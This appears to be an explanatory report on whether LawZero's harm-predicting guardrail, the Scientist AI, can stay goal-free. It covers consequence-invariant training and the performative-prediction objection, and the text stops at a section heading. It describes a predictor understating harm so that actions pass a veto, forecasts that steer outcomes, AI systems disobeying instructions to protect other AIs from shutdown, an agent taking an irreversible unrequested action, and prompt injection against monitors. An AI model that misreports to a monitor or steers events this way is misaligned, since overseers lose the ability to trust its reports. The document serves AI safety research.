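# Whether a Harm-Predicting Guardrail Can Itself Stay Non-Agentic

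## What a harm-predicting guardrail is, and what it means for it to lack goals

A harm-predicting guardrail is a safety mechanism that checks the actions of an AI agent, called the monitored agent, before they take effect. It has two parts. The harm predictor is a trained model that takes a description of a proposed action and outputs the probability that the action will cause harm. The veto rule is a fixed rule that blocks the action when this probability reaches a threshold. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit research institute he founded in 2025, want to build such a guardrail around a predictor that is very capable but has no goals of its own. Researchers disagree about whether such a predictor is possible.

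### A single veto

Suppose the monitored agent maintains a company's servers and proposes to install a software patch, a case like the one Lu and Bengio (2026) use in *AI Safety*. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, to interrupt an essential service, or to introduce another security weakness. If the predictor gives a 0.3 probability of interrupting a service and the company has set its threshold for that harm at 0.1, the veto rule blocks the patch. Ordinary, inspectable code, called the scaffold, queries the predictor and applies the rule. After a veto, the scaffold can refer the decision to a person or fall back on a safer action.

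The guardrail checks an action before it is taken because some actions cannot be undone. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately told it to reverse this, but it could not.

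What counts as "harm" also needs interpretation, because a company's safety instructions can be read in several ways. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose that the guardrail estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading, which makes the guardrail stricter when an instruction is ambiguous.

A later version of the rule, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the risk of harm from releasing an output with the risk from doing nothing. The guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. If the unpatched server would fail with probability 0.02, a patch that raises the probability to 0.3 raises the log-odds by about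 3. If the server would fail with probability 0.28 anyway, a patch that raises it to 0.3 raises the log-odds by only about 0.1, so the patch adds little risk. A plain threshold of 0.1 on the probability of harm would block both patches. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes abstaining is the cautious choice, and that the threshold needs a separate analysis where inaction is itself risky.

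The guardrail needs to be a strong predictor because a weak one will miss what a strong agent is doing. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. A predictor that strong raises a question about goals that a simple one would not. If it had preferences about the world, it could report a harm probability of 0.05 for a dangerous action that served them, and the veto rule would let the action through.

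### What the number is supposed to mean

A guardrail's harm predictor should at least be calibrated. This means that among all the actions to which it assigns a harm probability of 0.3, about 30 percent would cause harm, and likewise for every other value. A useful predictor must also distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, which calibration does not guarantee. If 2 percent of all proposed actions are harmful, a predictor that assigns every action a probability of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but with a blocking threshold of 0.1 it never blocks anything.

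Scoring rules reward both qualities. A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade by reporting exactly what it believes. The Brier score, the best-known example, is the squared error of the probability. If the forecaster reports q, the score is (1 − q)² when harm occurs and q² when it does not, and lower is better. For a forecaster who believes that the probability is p, the expected score is

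p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²  
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not contain q, so the forecaster can affect only the first, which is smallest when q = p. With a belief of 0.3, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 0.05, which is low enough to get the patch past the veto rule, worsens the expected score to about 0.27. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy, but only if p stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. That assumption may not hold for a guardrail, because its forecasts decide which actions go ahead.

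The scoring rule explains why a predictor should report its belief, but not what that belief should be. LawZero proposes the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed body of data by Bayes' rule. The calculation starts from a set of theories about how the world works. Each theory gets a weight proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data. In the 2025 proposal, the prior favors short theories. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The answer to a question is the weighted average of all the theories' answers.

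Averaging over theories makes the guardrail safer because a model that settles on a single theory can miss a risk. Suppose two theories of the company's servers fit the records equally well and are equally simple. The first gives a 0.55 probability that the patch interrupts service, and the second gives 0.05. The posterior probability is the average, 0.3, and the guardrail blocks the patch. A model that settled on one theory could have chosen the second and estimated the risk at only 0.05. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training can lead to this mistake, since a network that assigns all its probability to one good explanation scores as well on its training data as a network that spreads it over several.

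No computer can calculate the full average for any interesting question. The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with wet grass. If it is raining, the probability that the grass is wet is fairly easy to estimate. Inferring the probability of rain from wet grass is harder because it requires weighing rain against every other cause, including snow, sleet and a neighbor's sprinkler, along with everything else the question leaves unstated. The number of combinations grows exponentially. The proposed workaround is amortized inference, in which engineers train a neural network once, at great expense, to approximate these calculations quickly at run time. In the design that Bengio's group calls the Scientist AI, one component generates theories, and a second, the amortized inference network, uses them to answer questions and serves as the harm predictor.

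The 0.3 can differ from the truth for two reasons. First, the network may not compute the posterior accurately, because computing power is finite. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating this error and using a stricter threshold where it is large. Second, the posterior may itself be wrong, because the data are thin or the prior is bad. An honest predictor, as the 2026 paper uses the term, can make both kinds of error, but its answers do not depend on the effects they will have.

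### Three senses of "agentic"

People who ask whether such a predictor is an agent may be asking about its training, its dispositions or its surroundings.

A model is agentic in the training sense if its developers trained or selected it for the consequences of its outputs. A chatbot that developers reward when users approve of its replies is an example. LawZero's design rules this out through what it calls consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed outputs.

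The dispositional sense concerns what the finished model would do. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent causally, roughly as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world in a different way. To apply this test to the patch example, suppose engineers secretly rewired the veto rule so that high numbers let an action through and low numbers blocked it. A predictor that wanted the patch stopped, and knew about the rewiring, would switch from a high number to a low one. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would still answer 0.3, because the wiring doesn't affect what the patch would do once installed. The test works only for questions about what would happen if the patch were installed. If asked whether the service will be interrupted tonight, even a disinterested predictor should change its answer, because the wiring affects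 whether anyone installs the patch.

A model is agentic in the system sense if it is part of a larger system that pursues goals. Bengio and colleagues grant that this can happen to their predictor, since a scaffold may call both an untrusted agent and the guardrail, and the resulting system may be agentic even if the predictor on its own is not.

A predictor can lack goals in one of these senses but not in another, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Developers can verify the training sense by inspecting how they trained the model. The dispositional sense matters most for trusting the 0.3, but it is much harder to check. In this report, calling the predictor "non-agentic" means that it does not select outputs for their effects on the world, which is the dispositional sense. LawZero's case depends on inferring this disposition from how the predictor is trained.

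### The three pillars

LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI*, an overview for general readers by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, for example, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favor behavior that leads to them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero aims to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

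Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that an AI is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and means of acting. However intelligent a system is, it cannot affect the world without means of acting, and without goals it has no reason to use those means in any particular direction. They claim that removing one of the three would be enough to deal with most risks of losing control of an AI, but they restrict two for redundancy.

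In this account, a system is goal-directed if, all else being equal, it prefers one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers made errors on one class count double. Developers who want a cautious guardrail should therefore put the caution in the threshold, where people can read it and argue about it, because training the predictor to exaggerate harm would give it a preference of this kind. The 2026 paper makes the guardrail as a whole deliberately sensitive to consequences, through an explicit rule outside the predictor.

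The limit on affordances is less clear-cut. The predictor can only output a probability, and ideally each question has only one correct probability, which leaves no room for choice. Bengio and colleagues concede that a real network will only approximate that value, so some room remains. A veto rule also lets the probability determine whether an action goes ahead, as with the patch blocked in the example. If a guardrail checks every action of a powerful agent, its predictor has some influence over all of them.

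### From oracle AI to the Scientist AI

The idea descends from oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined how to control and use such a system. Bengio and colleagues describe this older work as trying to get a disinterested oracle by containing an already formed superintelligence. They aim instead to shape the system during training so that it is unlikely to develop preferences, which would make containment much less necessary.

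Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) formalized the guardrail mathematically in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They studied a system that rejects any action whose probability of violating a safety constraint is too high, and used the posterior over theories to derive upper bounds on the true probability of harm. They left the question of where data about harm would come from to later work.

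The February 2025 paper expanded this idea into the Scientist AI, which had three intended uses: helping human scientists, guarding against unsafe agents, and researching how to build smarter AI safely. The paper proposed fine-tuning an existing language model to serve as a guardrail in the short term. The long-term plan was to train a predictor from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate human writers may also have picked up human drives. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

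The 2026 paper gives the fullest argument for safety so far. It proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under stated assumptions about training and about how rare such predictors are. The argument concerns a design, and the paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm for doing so. It also leaves empirical testing of several of the argument's assumptions to future work. It covers only misalignment that arises inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that others might build on top of it.

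As of late 2026, the guardrail is still being built. Fornasiere and colleagues describe ongoing tests of each component at increasing scales, with much still to do. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 magazine article very sympathetic to LawZero, reports that the institute plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. For now, the case for a goalless predictor has to be judged mainly on argument, and there are three views of it.

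Bengio and LawZero hold that a predictor can be very capable and still have no goals, provided its training rewards it only for matching what a fixed body of evidence supports. Some researchers object that when a prediction can change the probability of what it predicts, rewarding accuracy can amount to rewarding the predictor for steering events. Others think agency belongs to the whole system that acts on the predictor's answers, not to the predictor itself.

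## The view that a predictor trained only on fixed data has no goals

Bengio and his colleagues argue that AI systems pick up unwanted goals from their training, so a different kind of training could produce a capable system without them. They trace these goals to two sources, learning to imitate human writing and then learning from rewards for completing tasks or giving answers that people approve of. In a 2026 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed to AI systems that had disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as reward-seeking because the systems gain nothing by it, but it could come from imitating people, who protect others like themselves. His proposed design removes both sources and puts any goals the whole system needs into code that people can read.

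### Learning from text without imitating it

The first step is contextualization, which changes how the training data records human writing. Suppose a software vendor's website states that a patch will not interrupt any service. A conventional language model learns to produce sentences like this. A contextualized dataset instead records that the vendor made the statement on that page and date. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and it is true even if the vendor is wrong. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, including text that makes no claim. For example, the record that a certain person said "Hello!" can be true or false even though the greeting itself is neither.

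Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if the internet were full of text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to say so too, and each extra copy would make this worse. A predictor trained on contextualized records would only learn more about the people who make the claim. The same reasoning applies to goals. The predictor treats a story in which a machine schemes to avoid being shut down as evidence about what people write, and never has to continue it in the machine's voice. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that models trained on text about undesirable behavior become more likely to behave that way. LawZero expects contextualization to prevent this.

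A guardrail must predict whether the patch will interrupt a service, and a record of the vendor's opinion does not settle that. The design therefore uses latent variables, which are quantities the model has to infer because the data do not show them. Whenever a record reports a person's claim, the predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim is true and use that estimate to help explain why the person made it. Other explanations, such as the vendor's wish to sell software, compete with the truth of the claim.

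Suppose the predictor starts with a 0.3 probability that the patch interrupts a service. The vendor describes 99 percent of its safe patches as safe, but also 90 percent of its unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the vendor's assurance lowers the probability only to about 0.28. Approval from an independent tester who approves 95 percent of safe patches and 10 percent of unsafe ones would lower it from 0.3 to about 0.04. A thousand copies of the vendor's statement would add almost nothing, because they all come from the same sales department.

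After training, the scaffold's queries use the form that the dataset uses only for facts. They are about whether the patch will interrupt a service, rather than what an engineer would say about it.

The network may not learn the intended meaning of the factual form. Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data are communication acts, so the network will rarely see a confirmed fact about, for example, what people want. It might treat "this is true" as "most experts would say this". Bengio and colleagues reply that real facts explain more of the data with fewer assumptions. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact accounts for laboratory reports, textbook passages and arguments in several languages, while a distorted meaning would need a separate adjustment for each. They present this as an assumption for experiments to check. One test would compare the predictor's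 answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim.

### A target with only one right answer

Training reduces an objective, a number that measures how far the predictor is from its target. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that equals zero when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior and is positive otherwise, so the posterior is its unique minimum.

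Proponents of this view choose the posterior as the training target because the prior and the data completely determine its answers. Nothing in the calculation refers to what happens after someone reads the result, so the target contains no goal for the network to learn. It also matters that each question has only one optimal answer. If 0.05 and 0.3 were both optimal answers about the patch, training could not correct a predictor that picked whichever one served a hidden purpose.

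Bengio and colleagues describe one exception in their 2025 paper. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the event both occur, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, both numbers are zero and any answer fits. They propose that the guardrail reject questions with impossible premises, and also those with extremely improbable ones, because numerical errors could leave the answers similarly unconstrained.

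The objective also penalizes answers that contradict one another. The predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over latent statements suggested by a second network, the Explainer. *Latent Coherence*, a study of whether current language models give consistent probabilities, uses this design as its main example. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains, the two routes should agree in a well-trained predictor because of the law of total probability:

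P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Here X is the event in question and the sum runs over the possible cases z. Suppose the predictor gives a 0.75 probability that the vendor tested the patch on the company's operating system. Suppose it also gives a 0.1 probability of an interruption if the vendor did and 0.9 if the vendor did not. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. If the predictor's direct answer is 0.05, the two estimates conflict, and training pushes the predictor to remove the conflict. Keeping the false 0.05 would require distorting its other estimates, which also affect its answers about other patches and vendors.

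Bengio and colleagues expect this to put sustained deception at a disadvantage. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That conclusion is most convincing for a predictor that has nearly reached the posterior. A real network stops some distance away. To deal with the remaining errors, Bengio and colleagues need a separate argument that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

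Fornasiere and colleagues propose starting training from random weights, because a random network has neither the intelligence nor the coherence to pursue anything. Both the starting point and the target of training therefore lack goals. They acknowledge that the difficult part is making sure the network does not acquire goals during training.

### No memory, and goals only in the scaffold

The predictor is also stateless: its answer depends only on the current question. It cannot store anything for later, and if the scaffold submits the same question twice, the predictor gives the same answer. An agent following a plan usually has to track its progress. A predictor with the goal of approving ten actions that were harmful only in combination would have to recognize each action in the series from the question alone.

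Statelessness is a limited protection because a query can contain information about the past. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a hidden agent might work out its situation from details in a query. They suggested not mentioning the AI, or asking about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect. These remedies are harder to apply to a guardrail. The 2026 design allows the scaffold to include earlier queries when it asks about harm. A company would have good reason to include them, since a monitored agent can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. But this history would give the predictor much of the information it was not supposed to carry between queries.

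Anything in the system that requires a goal belongs in the scaffold. The scaffold selects questions and determines whether to search a database or release an answer. Bengio and colleagues require every such choice to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. Auditors might never find a preference hidden in a network's weights. A guardrail's scaffold can be very simple. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a non-agentic prediction of the probability of harm is enough to stop a bad action.

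### Removing consequences from the training signal

Contextualization deals with goals learned by imitation, but a predictor could also learn to steer events because steering makes its predictions more accurate. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict how the team will do. The player can guarantee being right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

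The remedy is consequence-invariant training. Informally, this means training without any signal that favors or disfavors a predictor because of the consequences of its deployed answers, whether those consequences have already happened or are only predicted or wanted. The requirement applies to the objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

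Suppose engineers try two checkpoints as guardrails for a month each. If they keep the first because the servers had fewer outages, they break the rule, even though fewer outages are desirable. That checkpoint may have prevented outages by exaggerating the risk of every patch. They would also break the rule by keeping the checkpoint whose forecasts came true more often, because a predictor can improve that record by making events fit its forecasts. They can choose the checkpoint that better fits the fixed dataset without breaking the rule. Results from the trial can enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but they cannot affect the current training run.

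Bengio and colleagues describe one way to build such a training process. The first part of the objective trains the network to learn explanations from the recorded data, such as a theory of how patches cause outages. The second part trains the predictor to use those explanations to answer questions about the future. A stop-gradient prevents errors in the second part from changing what the network learned in the first. Bengio and colleagues have not yet determined whether this construction satisfies the formal version of the requirement.

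Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor "disinterested", but their wording differs between versions of the paper. In the copy on LawZero's website, they write that the predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about. In the version dated July 14, 2026, they write that it "is given no stake". The first phrase describes the finished model's disposition, while the second describes only its training.

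### Shuffling equally probable futures

The formal version of consequence-invariance describes how a preference would show up in a predictor's answers. If two futures are equally probable given the past, a predictor that prefers neither should treat them alike.

Suppose a program will choose tonight between server A and server B by tossing a fair coin. Now exchange the two outcomes in every possible world, together with everything that follows from them. Bengio and colleagues call an exchange of this kind a consequence shuffling, written σ. It must leave the past exactly as it was, and it must turn every event into one with the same prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question about an event y in a context x,

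Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In the example, the predictor must give A and B the same probability, 0.5 each. A predictor that assigned 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B would fail.

The Bayesian posterior always passes, and the proof is short. Write P₀ for the prior and D for the dataset. The posterior probability of y given x is

P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D).

Applying σ to both y and x leaves D unchanged, because the dataset records only the past. The numerator becomes the prior probability of σ(y and x and D), and the denominator becomes that of σ(x and D). A shuffling never changes prior probabilities, so the numerator, denominator and ratio all stay the same. The training target is therefore neutral between futures that the prior and the past don't distinguish. If the prior favors some outcome, the posterior can inherit that bias.

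A predictor can also pass without being any good. One that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly invariant.

Bengio and colleagues apply the invariance requirement to the training process rather than to the network at every stage of training, since a randomly initialized network makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly fail the test. The objective must give a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same score, and a training step from one predictor to another must be exactly as likely as the corresponding step between their shuffled counterparts.

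An objective that rewards outcomes cannot meet this requirement. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but one tends to bring about server A and the other server B, and the objective scores the first higher because it rewards A. After A and B are exchanged, the first predictor brings about B, so it must now score lower than the second. But if the objective were invariant, the exchange would not change either score, which contradicts the reversal in their ranking.

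This argument covers the clearest kind of violation. Bengio and colleagues say the exact relationship between the informal and formal versions still needs study. They add that the formal version is hard to test from a system's answers alone, although they think engineers could design an objective that satisfies it by definition.

### What an invariant predictor can still steer

Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show how much the property rules out. A value z starts at a whole number and moves one step right or left at each turn. The predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right, and its forecast becomes the actual probability, except that the actual probability always stays between 0.25 and 0.75. The predictor can therefore choose any forecast between those limits and be correct.

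A predictor with the goal of bringing the value to 10 could forecast 0.75 whenever the value was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above. The value would then drift toward 10 by an average of half a step per turn. Starting from 0, it would reach 10 in about 20 turns, and every forecast would have been accurate.

Invariance prevents this. Consider a shuffling that mirrors the whole walk around 0, so that 5 becomes −5, a step right becomes a step left, and a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.25. The mirrored worlds are as probable as the originals, provided that the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely, which is a modeling choice in the example. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

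Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Its forecasts at −5 and 5 have to add up to 1, and its forecast at 0 has to be 0.5.

| What the predictor does | Forecast at −5 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 5 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives the value toward 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Drives the value toward 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Drives the value away from 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
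| Does not steer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

An invariant predictor can push the value from 5 toward 10 only if it pushes equally hard from −5 toward −10, so it cannot bring the value to 10 from both sides of 0. It can bring the value to 0 from both sides, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The same equation also allows a predictor to drive the value away from 0 in whichever direction it has already moved.

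Invariance protects against steering toward a target only if the target has equally probable counterparts. If 0 stood for a complete shutdown of the company's servers, a predictor could steer toward the shutdown and still be invariant. Many real harms may be like this, since a night with a total outage is less probable than a normal night and no permitted shuffling swaps the two.

In a second example, Bengio and colleagues show how more symmetry gives more protection. They arrange the values in a ring and shift the starting point by a random amount after deployment. All positions are then interchangeable, so an invariant predictor cannot drive the value to any particular position. For a real harm, the protection depends on how many equally probable counterparts the event has and on whether the predictor's questions can describe them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do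 not analyze it.

Invariance gives no protection when the past determines the future. Suppose a security certificate is certain to expire at midnight. There is no equally probable future in which it stays valid, so no shuffling can change the expiry. A predictor could give the expiry a probability of 0.05 without violating invariance. The objective would still penalize that answer, but only for being inaccurate, since the posterior probability is close to 1. This changes if the outcome depends on the number the predictor releases, because that number lies in the future and a shuffling can change it.

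A guardrail will face many questions of the certificate kind. For example, the code and the current state of the system often determine almost entirely whether running a script would delete a database. On such questions, invariance adds little to the requirement that the predictor match the posterior.

### Predicting harm without a stake in preventing it

A harm predictor has to forecast consequences, and consequence-invariant training allows this. Developers can train it on questions about the effects of actions, including its own answers. The training penalizes the predictor only for departing from the posterior on these questions, not for the consequences themselves.

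In the patch example, a predictor trained to match the posterior reports 0.3. If engineers instead rewarded it for every night without an interruption, it would do best to report 0.9 for any patch that carried some risk, because a blocked patch causes no interruption. It would then be an agent with a goal, although a cautious one.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compares the predictor to a weather model that does not care what the weather is. The comparison conveys the intended indifference, but unlike a weather forecast, a guardrail's forecast helps determine what happens. LawZero defines "caring" very broadly, as the consequences of a system's outputs influencing those outputs. By that definition, even an honest predictor "cares" when asked to forecast the effects of its own answer, because it has to take those effects into account. The argument that the predictor has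 no goals therefore depends on defining caring more narrowly, as choosing an answer because of its effects.

The guardrail as a whole does choose in this way. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing that number, the scaffold has the predictor compare the risk of harm with and without the release. The predictor estimates a 30 percent chance of harm from the release, which is far too high, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

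Bengio and colleagues argue that this does not give the predictor a goal, because the preference against harm is in the veto rule, outside the network. Raising the company's threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 would allow the patch without changing the predictor's estimate of 0.3. The separation holds only while the results of vetoes do not shape the predictor. Engineers who kept adjusting the network until the guardrail approved fewer harmful actions would move the preference from the rule into the predictor.

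The predictor's indifference has a drawback, which LawZero accepts. LawZero describes the predictor as neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle, but it does not care about the principle, so the people who define harm and set the threshold have to supply all of the concern for safety.

### What the argument leaves out

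Besides misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues leave the following problems outside their argument:

- **Honest mistakes** that come from too little data or computing power.
- **Hazards that the posterior underestimates.** They measure safety against the posterior and not against the truth.
- **Rigged data or priors.** Someone could select the training data so that the honest posterior itself leads to harm.
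- **Adversarial queries.** These include prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains hidden instructions. The authors see reasons to expect some resistance, but leave the analysis to future work.
- **Beliefs that the network cannot put into words.** The Explainer reveals only what the system can express in language.
- **Several predictors at once.** The result applies to a single predictor, and the authors do not know whether it holds when several interact.
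- **The definition of harm.** Designers have to specify the harmful event, and the authors call this an important and very difficult question that they do not resolve.

They also assume, without proof, that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk of a long deployment within an acceptable limit. The veto rule checks one decision at a time, so many small risks that each pass could add up to a large one. A company would have to verify this assumption for its own system.

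For a guardrail, the most important exclusion is probably adversarial queries, because the monitored agent writes the proposals that the predictor judges.

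## The view that rewarding accuracy can reward steering

LawZero's footballer could make a forecast come true by playing badly. A harm predictor can affect events through its forecasts, because people and software act on them. On this view, rewarding accuracy can reward steering because some forecasts make the world easier to predict than others. This could happen even if the predictor started with no preference about servers or people, as long as it was under pressure to score well.

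AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gave an early version of the argument in his October 2019 short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". Predict-O-Matic is a machine meant only to forecast accurately, but it interferes with the world in ways its builders did not intend. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, for example, they rise. The web page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely once made, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely.

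The academic term for both is performative prediction. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in this field look for algorithms that produce models that work well on the data those models bring about. This aim is sensible for a lender whose credit scores change how its customers behave. It is more worrying in a guardrail, because a model can predict well by bringing about data that are easy to predict.

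### Why predictable worlds score better

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a model that learns from historical stock prices and news. Its developers ask it for a stock's price a year from now and trade on the answer. If the model accounts for this trading, it can forecast a decline that comes true because the forecast causes a sell-off. The forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after its own effect on events is counted.

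A forecast of a rise might also have been a fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model maximizing its accuracy would favor whichever outcome its forecast made most certain. They worry about this because highly predictable worlds are not generally good, and they note that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

The expected Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the event's true probability p, plus p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who can influence the event has an incentive to push p toward 0 or 1, which shrinks the second term. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.05.

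Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refuse to act on forecasts that lead to terrible outcomes, this only favors futures that look good to the people reading the forecasts, who may judge a distant and complicated future badly. Even a forecast of an obviously bad outcome can be self-fulfilling. For example, investors who expect a price to fall each do best to sell, even though they would all be better off if it rose.

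### A false forecast with the best score

Suppose a company publishes a forecast of the probability that its servers will fail tonight. Customers who see a high number rush to download their files, and the extra traffic makes a failure more likely. If the company publishes the forecast p, the probability of a failure becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

The only fixed point is 1/3, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. A predictor that reports 1/3 is exactly right, but this is not the report with the best score. The expected Brier score is

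f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²  
= 0.2 + 0.2p²,

which is lowest at p = 0. Reporting 1/3 has an expected score of 0.222. Reporting 0 has an expected score of 0.200, although the true probability of a failure is then 0.2. The false report adds a squared error of 0.04, but it calms the customers, and this reduces the uncertainty term from 0.222 to 0.16.

A guardrail that relied on this forecast would make a dangerous mistake. With a threshold of 0.1, both 1/3 and 0.2 call for a veto, but 0 does not. (A veto would itself change the probability of harm, which can create further fixed points.)

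The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, makes the understatement smaller. This rule gives a report of 0 an infinite penalty if the servers fail. The best report is about 0.18, when the true probability is about 0.27.

The direction of the error depends on how people react and how likely the harm was to begin with. With the Brier score, three cases come out as follows:

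| Situation | Probability of harm after forecast p | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast | True probability after the best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers rush to download files | 0.2 + 0.4p | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The same rush, on less reliable servers | 0.5 + 0.4p | 0.83 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Staff take precautions | 0.3 − 0.2p | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The last case may be the most common for a guardrail, since warnings usually make people more careful. The best-scoring predictor then exaggerates the danger slightly, which makes the servers a little safer. But it is agentic, because it chooses its answer for the effect on events. In the first case, the same predictor would understate the danger.

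### How general the problem is

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. In the paper's setup, an expert, either a person or an AI, assigns probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. A function f gives the expert's beliefs after each possible report. The expert knows f, but the person asking the question does not. A report is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. In the server example, the performatively optimal report is 0.

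They show that for any strictly proper rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some probability, there is a world where that point is the only fixed point but another report scores better. The proof starts with a world where every forecast fulfills itself exactly, so if the expert reports 0.7, the probability becomes 0.7. Every report is then honest, but some have better expected scores because they make the outcome more certain. The proof then weakens the expert's influence slightly, so that each probability moves a little toward the chosen fixed point. All other reports are now slightly wrong, but expected scores have barely changed, so a report that clearly outscored the chosen fixed point before still does.

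Such worlds are the norm in a second theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues, which draws f at random from a broad class of smooth functions. The chance that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is then zero, leaving aside reports that rule out some outcome completely. This is because a small misreport near a fixed point adds almost nothing to the penalty for inaccuracy, while its effect on events is proportional to its size. In the server example, lowering the report from 0.333 to 0.323 adds only about 0.00004 in squared error but reduces the uncertainty term by about 0.00135.

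The paper also shows that, for a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the best-scoring report differs from the true probability by at most half the slope of f. The slope measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The server example has a slope of 0.4 and an error of 0.2, so it reaches the limit. With a slope of 0.02, the error could be at most 0.01. The incentive to steer is therefore weak when a forecast hardly affects events. This is less reassuring for a guardrail, whose purpose is to affect events. The bound also assumes that f is smooth, but a veto rule makes f jump at its threshold.

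Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to estimate the typical size of these errors. They generated 1,000 random linear functions over five outcomes and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. On average, the report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities, which is equivalent to moving about 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. These figures show that substantial errors are easy to produce, but they depend on how the random functions were drawn and don't measure how much influence a real guardrail would have.

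A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an action will cause harm. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some rule keeps the error as small as desired. But that rule must penalize mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For an influence of 0.4 and a permitted error of 0.01, their construction penalizes a mistake near 2/3 about 110 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. A network trained this way might estimate probabilities poorly where the penalties are light. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

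### Steering the choice between actions

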